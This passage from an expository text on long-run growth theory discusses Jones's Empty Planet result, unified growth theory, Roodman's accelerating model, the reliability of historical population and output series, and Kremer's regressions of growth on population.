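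Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable consensus on what the data behind these findings show, despite disputes about their meaning. The newest challenge concerns the step between research and growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked patenting by all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of R&D rose on average, and the link between a firm's patent growth and its labour productivity growth stayed fairly steady. But after controlling for patent growth, they found that firms' average growth fell.

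If patents are a good measure of ideas, firms are finding ideas as readily as ever, and something else is holding growth back. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes the problem to markets becoming worse at turning breakthroughs into productivity. A φ estimated from research effort and productivity growth reflects both how easily ideas are found and everything that affects how they become measured productivity. A low φ should therefore persist if easy discoveries are running out, but it could rise again if markets are at fault. In the latter case, a modern estimate would also be an even worse guide to the distant past.

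### When research effort stops growing

When n is zero, the formula gives a long-run growth rate g of zero. A constant population still keeps finding ideas, so technology rises without limit, but at an ever slower percentage rate. If the population shrinks, Jones shows that income per person instead approaches a ceiling while the number of people falls toward zero, which he calls the Empty Planet result.

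His model treats everyone as a potential inventor and leaves out land and capital. The table applies it to three populations, with λ = 1 and φ = −2. Today's income is set to 1, and income initially grows by 1% a year.

| Population growth | Income after 100 years | After 200 years | After 500 years | In the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1.8 | 2.7 | 7.6 | Grows by 0.33% a year |
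| Zero | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 | Rises without limit, ever more slowly |
| −1% a year | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Stops at 1.6 |

The ceiling in the last row equals the income that a constant population reaches after 100 years. A population that shrinks by 1% a year has a total future of exactly 100 person-years for each person now alive, so it does only as much research in all its remaining history as a constant population does in a century. With λ = 3/4 and φ = −1, the ceiling is 1.9 times present income. Even with φ = 1, it is only 2.7 times present income.

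Jones gives a half-life of 85 to 133 years for this process, meaning the time technology takes to get halfway to its ceiling. His formula yields those figures if the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, and about 50 to 75 years if it shrinks by 1%.

The case is plausible. Jones cites United Nations figures from 2019 that put fertility in high-income countries at 1.7 children per woman, below the slightly more than two needed to keep a population constant. Because ideas spread, each country's growth depends on the population of all the countries that create them, which may eventually include the whole world.

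Jones argues that more schooling can make up for fewer people indefinitely only if a fixed number of years in school makes each generation more skilled than the last by the same percentage. Since every child starts from scratch, it is more natural to expect 16 years of schooling to produce a high but constant level of skill. More machines per person do not sustain growth either, because machines wear out by 3% to 5% or more a year, much faster than populations shrink.

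Jones also considers whether policy could reverse the decline. Parents in his model have too few children because they ignore the ideas those children would contribute to everyone else. A government that took these ideas into account would encourage larger families, but if it waits too long, the best policy may be to let the population keep shrinking. After a long decline, so few new ideas appear relative to the existing stock that having more people no longer raises growth much.

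In the semi-endogenous model of *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), productivity and output can still outpace a falling population if the link from research to productivity is strong enough. Output per person can also rise in Jones's model while population falls, but only up to a ceiling.

### Why population stopped following output

The semi-endogenous formula takes population growth, n, as given. A model of the whole historical record also has to explain why people once turned higher output into more children and later did not. Kremer assumed this change in behaviour, whereas *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999; journal version 2001) derives it from parents' choices.

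People in this model divide their time between working and raising children, and they need a minimum level of consumption to survive. When wages are barely above that level, a raise lets people earn the minimum in less time, which leaves more time for children. At high wages, each hour spent on children costs more in lost earnings, and Jones assumes people are then willing to have fewer children in exchange for more consumption. Birth rates therefore rise and then fall as wages increase, while death rates fall throughout. Population growth is about zero at an income of $250 a year in 1990 dollars, peaks at a few thousand dollars, and declines at high incomes.

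Jones sets λ at 3/4, φ at 1/2 and land's share of output at one-third. An industrial revolution happens in the model if λ/(1 − φ) is larger than land's share, which is equivalent to Kremer's scale effect, B, being positive. With these values the ratio is 1.5, well above one-third. The simulation starts in 25,000 BCE with 3.34 million people and runs in 25-year steps. Even if institutions never change, it produces thousands of years of near-stagnation followed by a sharp rise in income, although it overestimates population along the way.

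To match Kremer's population series exactly, Jones lets two other factors vary over time. The first is a temporary loss of productivity, which he applies when population grew more slowly than the model would otherwise predict, such as during the centuries of the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. The second is the share of output that rewards inventors. In the model, this is also the share of workers who look for ideas, and Jones interprets it as a measure of property rights and other institutions that let people profit from their discoveries. He sets the share at 5% for the twentieth century and calculates that it must have been 0.4% in the nineteenth century and 0.003% at the start of the simulation.

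In Jones's simulation, the world produces 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as it did at the beginning. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108, the use of old ideas to find new ones for a factor of 4, and the larger share of output going to inventors for the remaining factor of 245. Before 1900, population and the inventors' share contributed about equally, and most of the gap between their contributions arises in the twentieth century. When Jones reruns the simulation with the share fixed at its nineteenth-century value, an industrial revolution still happens, but more than 300 years later. In his model, then, the feedback between people and ideas makes a takeoff inevitable, but its date depends largely on institutions.

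The factor of 245 should be treated with caution. Jones inferred the share of output that went to ancient inventors by solving for whatever value would make the model match the population data, rather than measuring it. The variable therefore absorbs the effect of anything else that made people more inventive, including writing, schooling and the scientific method. The exact fit to population is not evidence for the model, since he chose the values to produce it. The required values do look broadly plausible, which counts in the model's favour, and Jones chose φ = 1/2 for this reason. With a much higher φ, the model would match the data only if people around 5000 BCE had spent as much as 5% of output on rewarding invention.

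The simulation also offers an unusual interpretation of steady modern growth, as the top of a long hump in the growth rate. Consumption per person grows by an average of 1.6% a year in the twentieth century, 2.1% in the twenty-first and 2.0% in the twenty-second, then slows to 1.0% in the twenty-third and eventually to zero. Jones warns against taking the model's future seriously, with good reason, because its population growth peaks in 2025, about sixty years after the real peak, and its population passes 25 billion by 2100.

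The economists Oded Galor and David Weil give education a larger role in the fall in fertility. Their model, published in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil 2000), became the basis of unified growth theory, which tries to explain stagnation, takeoff and modern growth within one framework. *Unified Growth Theory* (Galor 2025) restates the argument, which starts from the familiar loop between population and technology. As the loop speeds up, technology begins to change so quickly that workers need schooling to keep up. Parents respond by spending some of their time and money on their children's education.

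At first this did not reduce family size, because technological progress also raised parents' incomes, and during early industrialisation families could afford both more children and more schooling. Population growth rose, but by less than technology improved, so income per person began to grow. As industrialisation continued, the return to education rose further, until parents chose to have fewer children and educate each one better. Population growth then stopped absorbing the gains from technology, and income per person could grow much faster.

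In the model, the transition needs no outside shock because the Malthusian equilibrium is stable only while technology improves slowly, and it disappears once the rate of improvement crosses a threshold. Galor prefers this account to treating the Industrial Revolution as a sudden event because productivity rose only gradually in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. He also cites records of nearly half a million descendants of European settlers in Quebec between 1608 and 1800. Settlers with moderately large families had more descendants after several generations than those with the largest families, apparently because they invested more in each child. This suggests that parents faced a trade-off between the number of children and each child's prospects even before industrialisation, though the evidence comes from one unusual population with plentiful land.

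The theory matters for growth projections because it implies that faster technological change lowers fertility, so a new burst of innovation would not by itself bring back the old feedback through population. But the theory explains why growth took off much better than why it settled near 2%. If more education drives modern growth, Jones's point about schooling applies, and the effect should weaken once most people have plenty of schooling.

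### The case that steady growth is only an assumption

Roodman argues that economists have been wrong to treat constant growth as normal. In his view, constant growth is hard to explain, while accelerating growth is easy. In the model behind his simulations, society reinvests part of its output in technology, physical capital, population and education. A fifth input, natural resources, is fixed.

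In an economy like this, steady growth almost never happens. In the single-variable equation, growth is constant only if B is exactly zero. With several inputs, their exponents must balance exactly. Otherwise, growth either keeps accelerating or dies out. Standard models avoid the problem by letting at least one input, often technology or population, grow at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman objects that such models produce steady growth only because economists have put it into them.

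His instability condition describes when an economy at a standstill will tip into explosion or decline. Suppose output rises by 1%, and society spends 1% more on every input. Capital, population and education each eventually rise by 1%. Technology rises by only 1/(1 − φ) percent, because φ below one makes further progress harder. The larger inputs then raise output again. If this second increase is more than 1%, each round is larger than the last and the economy is unstable. In its simplest form, the condition is

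1/(1 − φ) + (combined output share of the other inputs that people can expand) > 1

This form assumes that a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1% and has no net effect on how productively people reinvest in the other inputs. Roodman assigns capital, population and education 30% of output each, which leaves 10% for natural resources. The condition then holds for any φ above −9, as in Kremer's model with a land share of one-tenth. Roodman's estimate of about −3 therefore satisfies it.

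This is why he does not think that falling research productivity rules out acceleration. With φ = −3 and natural resources left out for simplicity, suppose that technology doubles while capital, population and education each grow 16-fold. Output and research spending then both rise 32-fold. Each unit of spending now adds only a sixteenth as much to the growth rate of technology, a much steeper fall in research productivity, relative to the progress made, than a φ near one would produce. But with 32 times as much spending, technology grows twice as fast as before. The other inputs also grow twice as fast, because reinvestment has risen 32-fold and their stocks only 16-fold.

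The example depends on the population growing 16-fold because output has grown. For most of history, higher output did lead to population growth, but this stopped after the demographic transition. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2021 report by Tom Davidson that dates the end of superexponential growth to this change, around 1900. Roodman's model includes a mild version of the transition, in which better technology shifts spending from having more children to educating them. Even so, population explodes along with output in his simulations, which is unlike anything in recent fertility data.

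Under Roodman's own condition, the economy settles into steady growth if population is removed from the feedback. With φ = −3, technology contributes 1/4 to the sum and the other three inputs contribute 0.9, for a total of 1.15. If population instead grows at a rate that does not depend on output, its share of 0.3 drops out and the total falls to 0.85. With population growing by 1% a year, output eventually grows by 2% a year and output per person by 1%.

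Falling research productivity matters much more in this version. If φ were −0.5, the value Roodman uses in his illustrations, technology alone would contribute 2/3 and the total would be 1.27 even without population. Growth would still accelerate, because capital and education would rise with output and support more research. With these shares, φ has to be below −1.5 for steady growth. The evidence from Bloom and colleagues therefore supports the view that growth stopped accelerating once population stopped responding to output, but it does not refute an accelerating model of the earlier period, when population did respond. The conclusion would change again if people could use output to buy a substitute for researchers, as they might with AI.

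Roodman also objects to population growth as the source of steady growth. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed roughly constant. Defenders of the semi-endogenous model can reply that growth depends on research effort, which grew by 4.3% a year after the 1930s as the country devoted more of its resources to research. American firms could also draw on a growing number of ideas from abroad. This removes the contradiction, but steady growth then looks partly like a coincidence, because research happened to expand quickly enough to offset both slower population growth and falling research productivity. Roodman concludes that the steady growth of the last two centuries could be a temporary departure from acceleration or the start of a lasting slowdown.

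## Choosing the population and output data

The data a researcher needs depend partly on the model. Population estimates are enough to test Kremer's simple model, but testing Roodman's, in which society reinvests part of its output, requires estimates of gross world product (GWP). Some methods of estimating early population or GWP assume part of the pattern that the fit is supposed to test.

### Population, output or income

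The evidence is better for ancient populations than for ancient incomes, but population stops tracking technology after the demographic transition. Roodman also thinks population is poorly suited to a one-variable equation, because the equation would treat people as the only source of more people and leave out the economy. He prefers GWP and, in his plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, calls it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate.

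GWP per person is harder to justify in such an equation, because societies reinvest total output rather than output per person. Another option is income per person at the economic frontier, which excludes the growth that poorer countries get from catching up. Roodman uses France, which was near the frontier in both Roman and modern times. From 1280 onward, the French series draws on wages and prices in documents such as the records of work on Chartres Cathedral, but its values for 10,000 and 5000 BCE are just world averages converted into other prices.

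Population and GWP followed similar paths until 1700. In Roodman's figures, GWP rose about 250-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700. Population rose 150-fold and income per person only 1.6-fold, so about nine-tenths of the doublings in output came from population. Since 1700, population and income per person have contributed about equally.

A researcher also has to choose between world totals and regional data. Kremer mainly uses world totals, because technologies such as iron tools could spread widely over thousands of years. Separate regions could provide independent tests for the period before 1500, when contact between continents was limited. But Roodman found that Eurasia dominates the world total throughout, and that the figures for the Americas are too few and too uncertain for his method.

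### Where the population figures come from

Genetic evidence concerns the breeding population that living people descend from, which can be much smaller than the total population at the time. Archaeological evidence can support estimates for some places and dates, but Newberry finds it too patchy for world totals, so the long-run series rely on educated guesses.

For dates before 10,000 BCE, both Kremer and Roodman use figures that Edward Deevey published in 1960. Deevey estimated that one million people were alive in 300,000 BCE by multiplying an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres by a density of 0.012 people per square kilometre. With this method, the population estimate grows whenever people settle new land, even if density stays the same. Newer figures are not clearly better. The economist Robin Hanson preferred an estimate of 500,000 people for the period between 1 million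 and 500,000 BCE, but Roodman noticed that the area and density behind it multiply to 9.65 million.

For population from 10,000 BCE to 1900, Kremer relies on McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). For dates after 200 BCE, McEvedy and Jones added up other authors' estimates for individual regions, which rest mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier dates, they used archaeological and anthropological evidence. The evidence is often thin, and they were open about this, writing that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For Burma, the atlas cites a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871, yet it gives population figures back to 400 BCE. Newberry notes that for the period before 10,000 BCE, McEvedy and Jones reasoned partly from the density of modern gorilla populations.

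Joining two sources can create or hide growth. Deevey's series and the atlas give different populations for 10,000 BCE, so Kremer used only Deevey's figures to calculate the growth rate between 25,000 and 10,000 BCE, which gives 0.0031% a year. Combining Deevey's figure for 25,000 BCE with the atlas's for 10,000 BCE would have given 0.0012%.

Roodman reports that the published population series rarely differ by more than 30%, but as De Long points out, their agreement doesn't show that they are correct. Most authors adjusted earlier estimates, and Newberry doubts that any of the series are truly independent. McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on work from the 1940s. Even for 1950, the estimates that the U.S. Census Bureau compares range from 2.40 to 2.56 billion.

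Some authors also expected a particular pattern of growth. Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002), in *Historical Population Estimates*, trace the consensus on world population since 1650 largely to one scholar, Walter Willcox. He wanted to show that population grew in the seventeenth century, as evidence of the global impact of European expansion, and they think this probably skewed his work. The demographer John Durand graded Colin Clark's estimates from A to D. He gave most of them a D, which meant that Clark had assumed a rate of population growth instead of using data from the time and place. Jean-Noël Biraben wrote that he drew a curve through published figures "and extended it into the past". A growth model fitted to such numbers may partly recover their authors' assumptions.

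Timothy Guinnane, an economist at Yale, makes a similar criticism of McEvedy and Jones. They often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, so he considers their figures a poor proxy for economic growth. If an author assumes that a prosperous region must have had many people, the resulting estimate cannot be evidence that population size caused the prosperity. Guinnane adds that researchers who rely on the atlas miss the improvements in population estimates since 1978.

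The main alternative is HYDE, a database of past population and land use that climate modellers use. Newberry slightly prefers it because its recent figures are better, but describes it as otherwise essentially identical to the atlas. Roodman avoids HYDE's population figures because they include values filled in between estimates, which a fitting procedure would treat as new information.

He does use HYDE's statement of its own uncertainty. The range is ±100% in 10,000 BCE, ±75% in 1 CE, ±25% in 1700, ±5% in 1900 and ±1% in 2000. These are rough judgements, since a range of ±100% extends down to zero people and the compilers attach no probabilities to any of them. Roodman writes the range as a fraction h, so that ±100% is h = 1, and gives each observation the weight

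1 / (1 + 2h²)

An observation from 10,000 BCE then counts a third as much as one from 2000, and an observation from 1 CE counts about half as much.

### Output and the missing years

Most estimates of world output are based on those of Angus Maddison, who calculated it for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870 and 1913, and for many later years. Even the later figures rely a good deal on reconstruction, because only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War.

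The Maddison Project, based at the University of Groningen, continues his work. Researchers cannot simply add up its regional figures to get a world total, because Newberry found signs that the regions leave gaps that change over time. Our World in Data offers a ready-made world series from 1 to 2025 CE, updated in July 2026, which combines the project's 2023 release with Maddison's 2010 figures and recent official statistics.

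This series values output at 2021 prices, while most published fits use 1990 prices. Multiplying every value by the same number would change s in the growth equation but not the scale effect, B. But a new set of prices also changes each country's weight in the world total, so anyone joining an old series to a new one should compare them over the years they share.

The table shows some of the values Kremer and Roodman used, with De Long's income figures for comparison. Monetary values are in 1990 dollars, and De Long's figures exclude his adjustment for new goods.

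| Year | Population, Kremer (millions) | Population, Roodman (millions) | Income per person, Roodman ($) | Income per person, De Long ($) | GWP, Roodman ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | 0.125 | 0.125 | 400 | 340 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 4 | 400 | 344 | 1.6 |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 5 | 404 | 381 | 2.0 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 50 | 444 | 471 | 22 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 168 | 467 | 404 | 78 |
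| 1000 | 265 | 265 | 453 | 494 | 120 |
| 1300 | 360 | 360 | 551 | 331 | 198 |
| 1500 | 425 | 438 | 625 | 512 | 274 |
| 1700 | 610 | 603 | 658 | 607 | 397 |
| 1950 | 2,516 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 2,138 | 5,318 |
| 1990 | 5,333 | 5,269 | 5,149 | 5,204 | 27,133 |

The two population columns are nearly the same because they share sources, but the two income columns differ in both level and direction of change because they fill the gaps in Maddison's record differently.

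Roodman sets income at $400 a year, Maddison's estimate of subsistence, for 10,000 BCE and earlier. Between that date and Maddison's first estimate, he assumes that the logarithm of income rose in proportion to the logarithm of population. Population increased 42-fold over those ten millennia and income rose from $400 to $467, so each doubling of population brings 2.9% more income. With p for population in millions, the rule is

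income per person = 400 × (p / 4)^0.041

In 1000 BCE, when population was 50 million, this gives $444. GWP is income times population, so before 1 CE it is proportional to p^1.041 and grows 1.041 times as fast as population. Any acceleration in the population figures, real or invented, reappears in GWP. The GWP series therefore contains no independent evidence about when early growth sped up.

The same kind of rule fills the gaps from 1 CE to 1500, and it can get the direction of short-run changes wrong. In a Malthusian economy, a plague should raise survivors' incomes by leaving them more land each, and historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death. In Roodman's series, average world income instead falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, because population fell.

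De Long inferred early incomes from population growth. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, each additional percentage point of annual population growth was associated with $1,165 more income per person. He applied this relationship to earlier periods, on the Malthusian assumption that populations grow faster when people live further above subsistence. He estimated income per person at about $340 for a population that is not growing and about $490 for one growing by 0.13% a year.

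This method counts an acceleration in population twice, first in the number of people and then in the income attributed to them, and it does the same with errors in the population figures. Roodman also objects that the relationship comes from a period when incomes were pulling away from the Malthusian level, so it may not hold for a period when they stayed close to it. Maddison's later estimates do not support the relationship well. They show income falling slightly between 1 and 1000 CE and then rising by a quarter by 1500, whereas De Long's series has most of the increase in the first of those intervals.

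In his introduction to Equitable Growth's reprint, *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), De Long called his income estimates "largely-Malthusian" and wrote that his thinking on many issues had changed. In 1998 he had also published an alternative series that holds income per person constant before 1500. That assumption favours the one-off transition view because it rules out any earlier rise.

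De Long's preferred series also adjusts for new kinds of goods, following William Nordhaus's argument that standard measures of output miss much of their benefit. De Long estimated that three-quarters of present spending goes on commodities that did not exist in 1800. He therefore multiplied the growth in income per person since 1800 by four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. This adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth over the two centuries after 1800 and nothing to growth before then. Roodman replies that goods also improved and became more varied between 800 and 1800. Adjusting only the later period makes the Industrial Revolution look like a sharper break, but leaving out the adjustment probably understates growth in both periods by unknown amounts.

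### Where to start and how to space the observations

Kremer starts a million years ago and checks his results on data from 200 BCE onward. Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because earlier figures are especially speculative and partly because he dates language to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Before people could describe an invention to strangers, a better hand axe may have spread only as fast as its makers' descendants did, so a model in which ideas are nonrival may not apply to that period.

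Starting the data in 10,000 BCE gives the adoption of farming a large role. In Kremer's data, population grew by 0.0045% a year from 10,000 to 5000 BCE and by 0.034% a year over the next millennium. If each growth rate is weighted by the number of years it covers, the first interval has over 40% of the weight in the record up to 1700. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reports that the statistical evidence for acceleration before the Industrial Revolution largely disappears when he leaves this interval out.

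Starting the fit in 1 CE avoids the least reliable population figures and matches the first year of Maddison's output estimates, but it also discards most premodern growth. Population rose 42-fold in the ten millennia before 1 CE but only 3.6-fold between then and 1700. The fit therefore depends mostly on the Industrial Revolution, which the accelerating model and the one-off transition view are both meant to explain.

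The researcher also has to decide how many modern observations to include. With annual GWP figures from 1950 onward, 70 of Roodman's 98 observations since 10,000 BCE are postwar, compared with 8 of 36 if he uses one figure per decade plus 2019. His method can in principle handle uneven spacing, because it calculates how probable each value is given the one before. But annual output may swing around a trend, with weak growth after a boom and a rebound after a recession. High output is then followed by slow growth, and since this pattern appears only in the modern data, it can make the scale effect look too small. He therefore mildly prefers the decade figures.

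Older observations are unevenly spaced too, and a growth rate averaged over 50 years is noisier than one averaged over 5,000, because a single war or epidemic can dominate it. One of Kremer's checks uses only ten periods of 200 years and a final one of 190, which makes the growth rates more comparable but leaves eleven observations.

### How much errors in the ancient figures matter

Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Seven of Kremer's observations fall in this period, during which population supposedly rose from 4 million to 100 million. The figures look smooth, roughly doubling each millennium from 7 million in 4000 BCE to 14, 27 and then 50 million in 1000 BCE. If one author made up the whole sequence from a general impression, it should not count as seven separate pieces of evidence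 in a fit.

Kremer had argued that random errors in the population data would bias the results against his model. Suppose that a population grows from 100 million to 110 million in a century, but the record puts the starting figure at 80 million. Measured growth is then 0.32% a year instead of 0.10%. Errors like this make small populations appear to grow quickly, whereas his model predicts that they grow slowly.

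He also argued that even large errors in estimates of ancient populations have little effect on growth rates. An error of a factor of two over the 275,000 years from 300,000 to 25,000 BCE changes the growth rate by only 0.00025 percentage points a year, while an error of 5% between 1600 and 1650 changes it by 0.1 points. The ancient errors therefore have little effect on a regression whose residuals are measured in percentage points. But although the early data establish that growth was close to zero, they cannot reliably show whether it doubled between one ancient millennium and another, which is the kind of change that a gradual acceleration requires.

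The argument about random error assumes that mistakes at different dates are unrelated. If every ancient figure were too high by the same percentage, growth rates would not change. But if the oldest figures were the most inflated, early growth would look too slow and the acceleration too strong. Kremer worried that the people who constructed the data had an "implicit model" in mind. He thought that McEvedy and Jones imagined population rising after major inventions such as farming and then levelling off, which would bias the data against his theory. He also noted that filling gaps with constant growth rates would favour exponential growth. These are reasonable inferences about the direction of the bias, but they cannot replace measurements. His checks with other data sets add little, because their compilers borrowed from one another, and one of them was Clark, whose estimates mostly rest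 on assumed growth rates.

Roodman tested how an error that increases with age would affect his fit. He refitted the model twice, first multiplying each GWP value by a factor based on HYDE's uncertainty range and then dividing by it. The factor was 2.7 for 10,000 BCE, 2.1 for 1 CE and 1.3 for 1700. The estimated scale effect changed by only about a tenth in either direction, which is good evidence that consistently overestimating or underestimating ancient output would not overturn his result. But neighbouring values move together in this test, so the shape of the ancient record changes little. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, for example, GWP grows 49-fold in the original series and 38-fold or 63-fold in the altered ones.

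Changing the estimate for a single date can matter more. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on Garfinkel's review, pointed out that the apparent acceleration after 1 CE depends heavily on the population estimate for that year. In Kremer's data, population grew by 0.037% a year in the ten millennia before 1 CE and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. If 255 million people were alive in 1 CE instead of 170 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, so growth slows. An error of that size is well within HYDE's range of ±75%. In Roodman's GWP series, growth would be equally fast in the two periods if output in 1 CE were about 80% higher than the recorded figure, which is slightly outside that range.

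Christiano accepted that the real error could be this large. He thought that losing the comparison removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration and should make everyone less certain, but does not affect the much larger contrast between ancient and modern growth.

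## Estimating how strongly growth depends on size

Two dates are enough for a rough estimate of the scale effect, B. If the growth rate is proportional to population raised to the power B, dividing one date's growth rate by another's cancels the constant s, and taking logarithms gives

B = ln(ratio of growth rates) / ln(ratio of populations)

In Kremer's data, the world had 170 million people in 1 CE and grew by 0.056% a year over the next two centuries. In 1950 it had 2,516 million people and grew by 1.82% a year over the next decade. Growth was about 33 times as fast at 15 times the population, so B, the ratio of the natural logs of these two multiples, is 3.48/2.69, or about 1.3. Other pairs of dates from the same data give very different values of B.

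| Dates compared | Ratio of populations | Ratio of growth rates | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE and 1950 | 629 | 405 | 0.93 |
| 1000 BCE and 1 CE | 3.4 | 0.40 | −0.7 |
| 1 CE and 1950 | 14.8 | 32.6 | 1.3 |
| 1950 and 1980 | 1.8 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

The longest comparison gives a B close to one, the value in Kremer's simple model. But growth was slower in 1 CE than in 1000 BCE, although population had more than tripled. The last pair alone would suggest exponential growth. Errors also matter more in short comparisons. A factor-of-two error in one growth rate changes B by 0.57 when comparing 1000 BCE with 1 CE, but by only 0.11 when comparing 10,000 BCE with 1950.

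The formula fails for periods when population was flat or falling, because zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. Four of Kremer's 37 growth rates are zero or negative, including those for the Mongol invasions, the Black Death and the Thirty Years' War. Dropping them would leave out the worst setbacks on record. A better method has to use every observation, which requires a rule for weighting each one and an assumption about how random events affect growth.

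### Fitting a curve to levels

The oldest method fits the solution of the growth equation directly to recorded levels. With t₀ for the calendar year of the singularity and C for a constant, the curve is

y = C / (t₀ − t)^(1/B)

In 1960, von Foerster and his colleagues fitted it to 24 estimates of world population and got an exponent of 0.99, which makes B about 1.01. They gave no margin of error, according to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), and later population data produced exponents from 0.7 to 1, so B could be anywhere from 1 to 1.4. Roodman suspects that they chose the date t₀ first. Once t₀ is fixed, the logarithm of y is a straight-line function of the logarithm of t₀ − t, which is easy to fit by hand.

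*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) fits such curves to Maddison's figures for 1 to 1973 CE, using exponents of one (B = 1) and two (B = 0.5) and choosing the other constants by least squares. The paper's measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. For world output, R² was 0.9986 with B = 0.5 and 0.9956 with B = 1. For population, it was 0.9963 with B = 0.5 and 0.9991 with B = 1. All four curves account for more than 99.5% of the variation, even though B differs by a factor of two and the singularities range from 1987 to 2065.

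Values calculated from the two output curves show why R² is so uninformative here. The table compares these values with Roodman's GWP series, which also relies on Maddison's data.

| Year | GWP, Roodman ($ billions) | Curve with B = 0.5 | Curve with B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 78 | 4 | 115 |
| 1000 | 120 | 18 | 231 |
| 1500 | 274 | 69 | 468 |
| 1820 | 741 | 513 | 1,365 |
| 1913 | 2,767 | 2,052 | 3,080 |
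| 1973 | 16,009 | 16,299 | 16,279 |

The curve with the higher R² puts output in 1 CE at about one-eighteenth of the recorded figure. This barely affects R², which is calculated from errors in dollars. The curve misses by $74 billion in 1 CE, nearly all of that year's output, but the same error in 1973 would be less than half a percent of output. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the twentieth century, even though the premodern record is what makes the theory interesting. Fitting the logarithm of output instead would make a given percentage error count equally at every date.

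Taking logarithms does not solve another problem, which is that each level depends on earlier levels. A plague that kills a third of the population lowers the figures for many later dates as well, so a run of points below the curve may reflect only one event. Standard errors that treat those points as independent will be too small. As far as Roodman could tell, most studies that fit levels report no standard errors.

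A plot can reveal more than R² does. If B = 1, the inverse of population, 1/N, falls in a straight line over time. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) plots 1/N and finds hyperbolic growth from 1700 to 2000, but the line bends around 1693, where the yearly increase in population quadrupled. Korotayev and Malkov's high R² does not reveal a bend. However, each plot can test only one value of B. Checking B = 0.5 would require plotting y^(−0.5) instead.

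### Regressing growth on population

Kremer instead compared the growth rate in each period with the population at its start. A plague then counts once, in the period when it happens, and the next period starts from the reduced population. His basic regression is

growth rate of p = constant + coefficient × p

with growth in percent a year and population in billions. His simple model predicts a constant of zero and a positive coefficient. If technological progress did not depend on population, the coefficient would be zero and the constant positive.

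| Periods used | Weighting | Coefficient (standard error) | Constant (standard error) | R² | Number of periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE | None | 0.524 (0.026) | −0.002 (0.036) | 0.92 | 37 |
| From 200 BCE | None | 0.537 (0.033) | −0.032 (0.054) | 0.91 | 27 |
| From 1 million BCE | By length | 0.504 (0.037) | 0.0004 (0.001) | 0.62 | 37 |
| From 200 BCE | By length | 0.548 (0.038) | −0.057 (0.025) | 0.79 | 27 |
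| From 200 BCE, evenly spaced | None | 1.11 (0.155) | −0.190 (0.060) | 0.85 | 11 |

In the first row, each additional billion people is associated with 0.52 percentage points more growth a year. The estimate is twenty times its standard error, and the constant is almost zero. The coefficient is an estimate of s, and the regression assumes that B is one. It is easy to confuse the coefficient with B because it happens to be close to some of Roodman's estimates of B. In Kremer's simple model, s equals research productivity divided by land's share of output. With a land share of one-third, each billion people would therefore improve technology by 0.17% a year.

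The weights give long periods more influence, because their growth rates should be less noisy. Kremer found that the squared errors of his regression are indeed roughly inversely proportional to the length of the period. Weighting hardly changes the coefficient but lowers R² from 0.92 to 0.62. Much of the unweighted fit comes from a few twentieth-century decades in which both population and growth were far higher than in any earlier period.

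The coefficient doubles when the periods are all about 200 years long, because growth speeds up within each period but the regression uses only the population at the start. In 1800, for example, the world had 0.9 billion people and was growing by 0.58% a year, but its growth from 1800 to 1990 averaged 0.94% a year. In an earlier draft, Kremer derived a version of the model that allows for periods of uneven length and reported similar results.

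Regressions for Europe, China and India since 200 BCE also give positive coefficients, of 1.55, 1.21 and 4.08. All three are larger than the world coefficient, as one would expect if each region drew on ideas from outside. Each region has only a fraction of the world's people, so a billion more people there would accompany a much larger increase in world population.

Two series that both rise over time can appear related when they are not. Kremer replied that population and its growth rate both rise ever faster, which few other variables do. The calendar year explains almost nothing when he adds it to the regression, although an exponential function of the year can replace population as the explanatory variable for some choices of its constant. He also tested whether the errors drift away from zero without returning, as they would if the relationship were a coincidence. The test rejected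 such drift at the strictest conventional significance level, but narrowly, with a statistic of −4.25 against a threshold of −4.23.

A more serious problem is that errors in neighbouring periods resemble each other. The Durbin-Watson statistic measures this and is close to 2 when errors are unrelated. In the weighted regression on the full record it is 0.84, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.6 between one error and the next. The standard errors therefore understate the true uncertainty, because the 37 periods contain less information than 37 independent ones would. Kremer thought the cause might be a change in the relationship around 200 BCE. When he used only the periods from 200 BCE to 1960, the statistic rose to 1.73.

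To estimate B itself, Kremer used nonlinear least squares, which searches for the values of the constant, K and B that minimise the squared errors in

growth rate of p = constant + K × p^B

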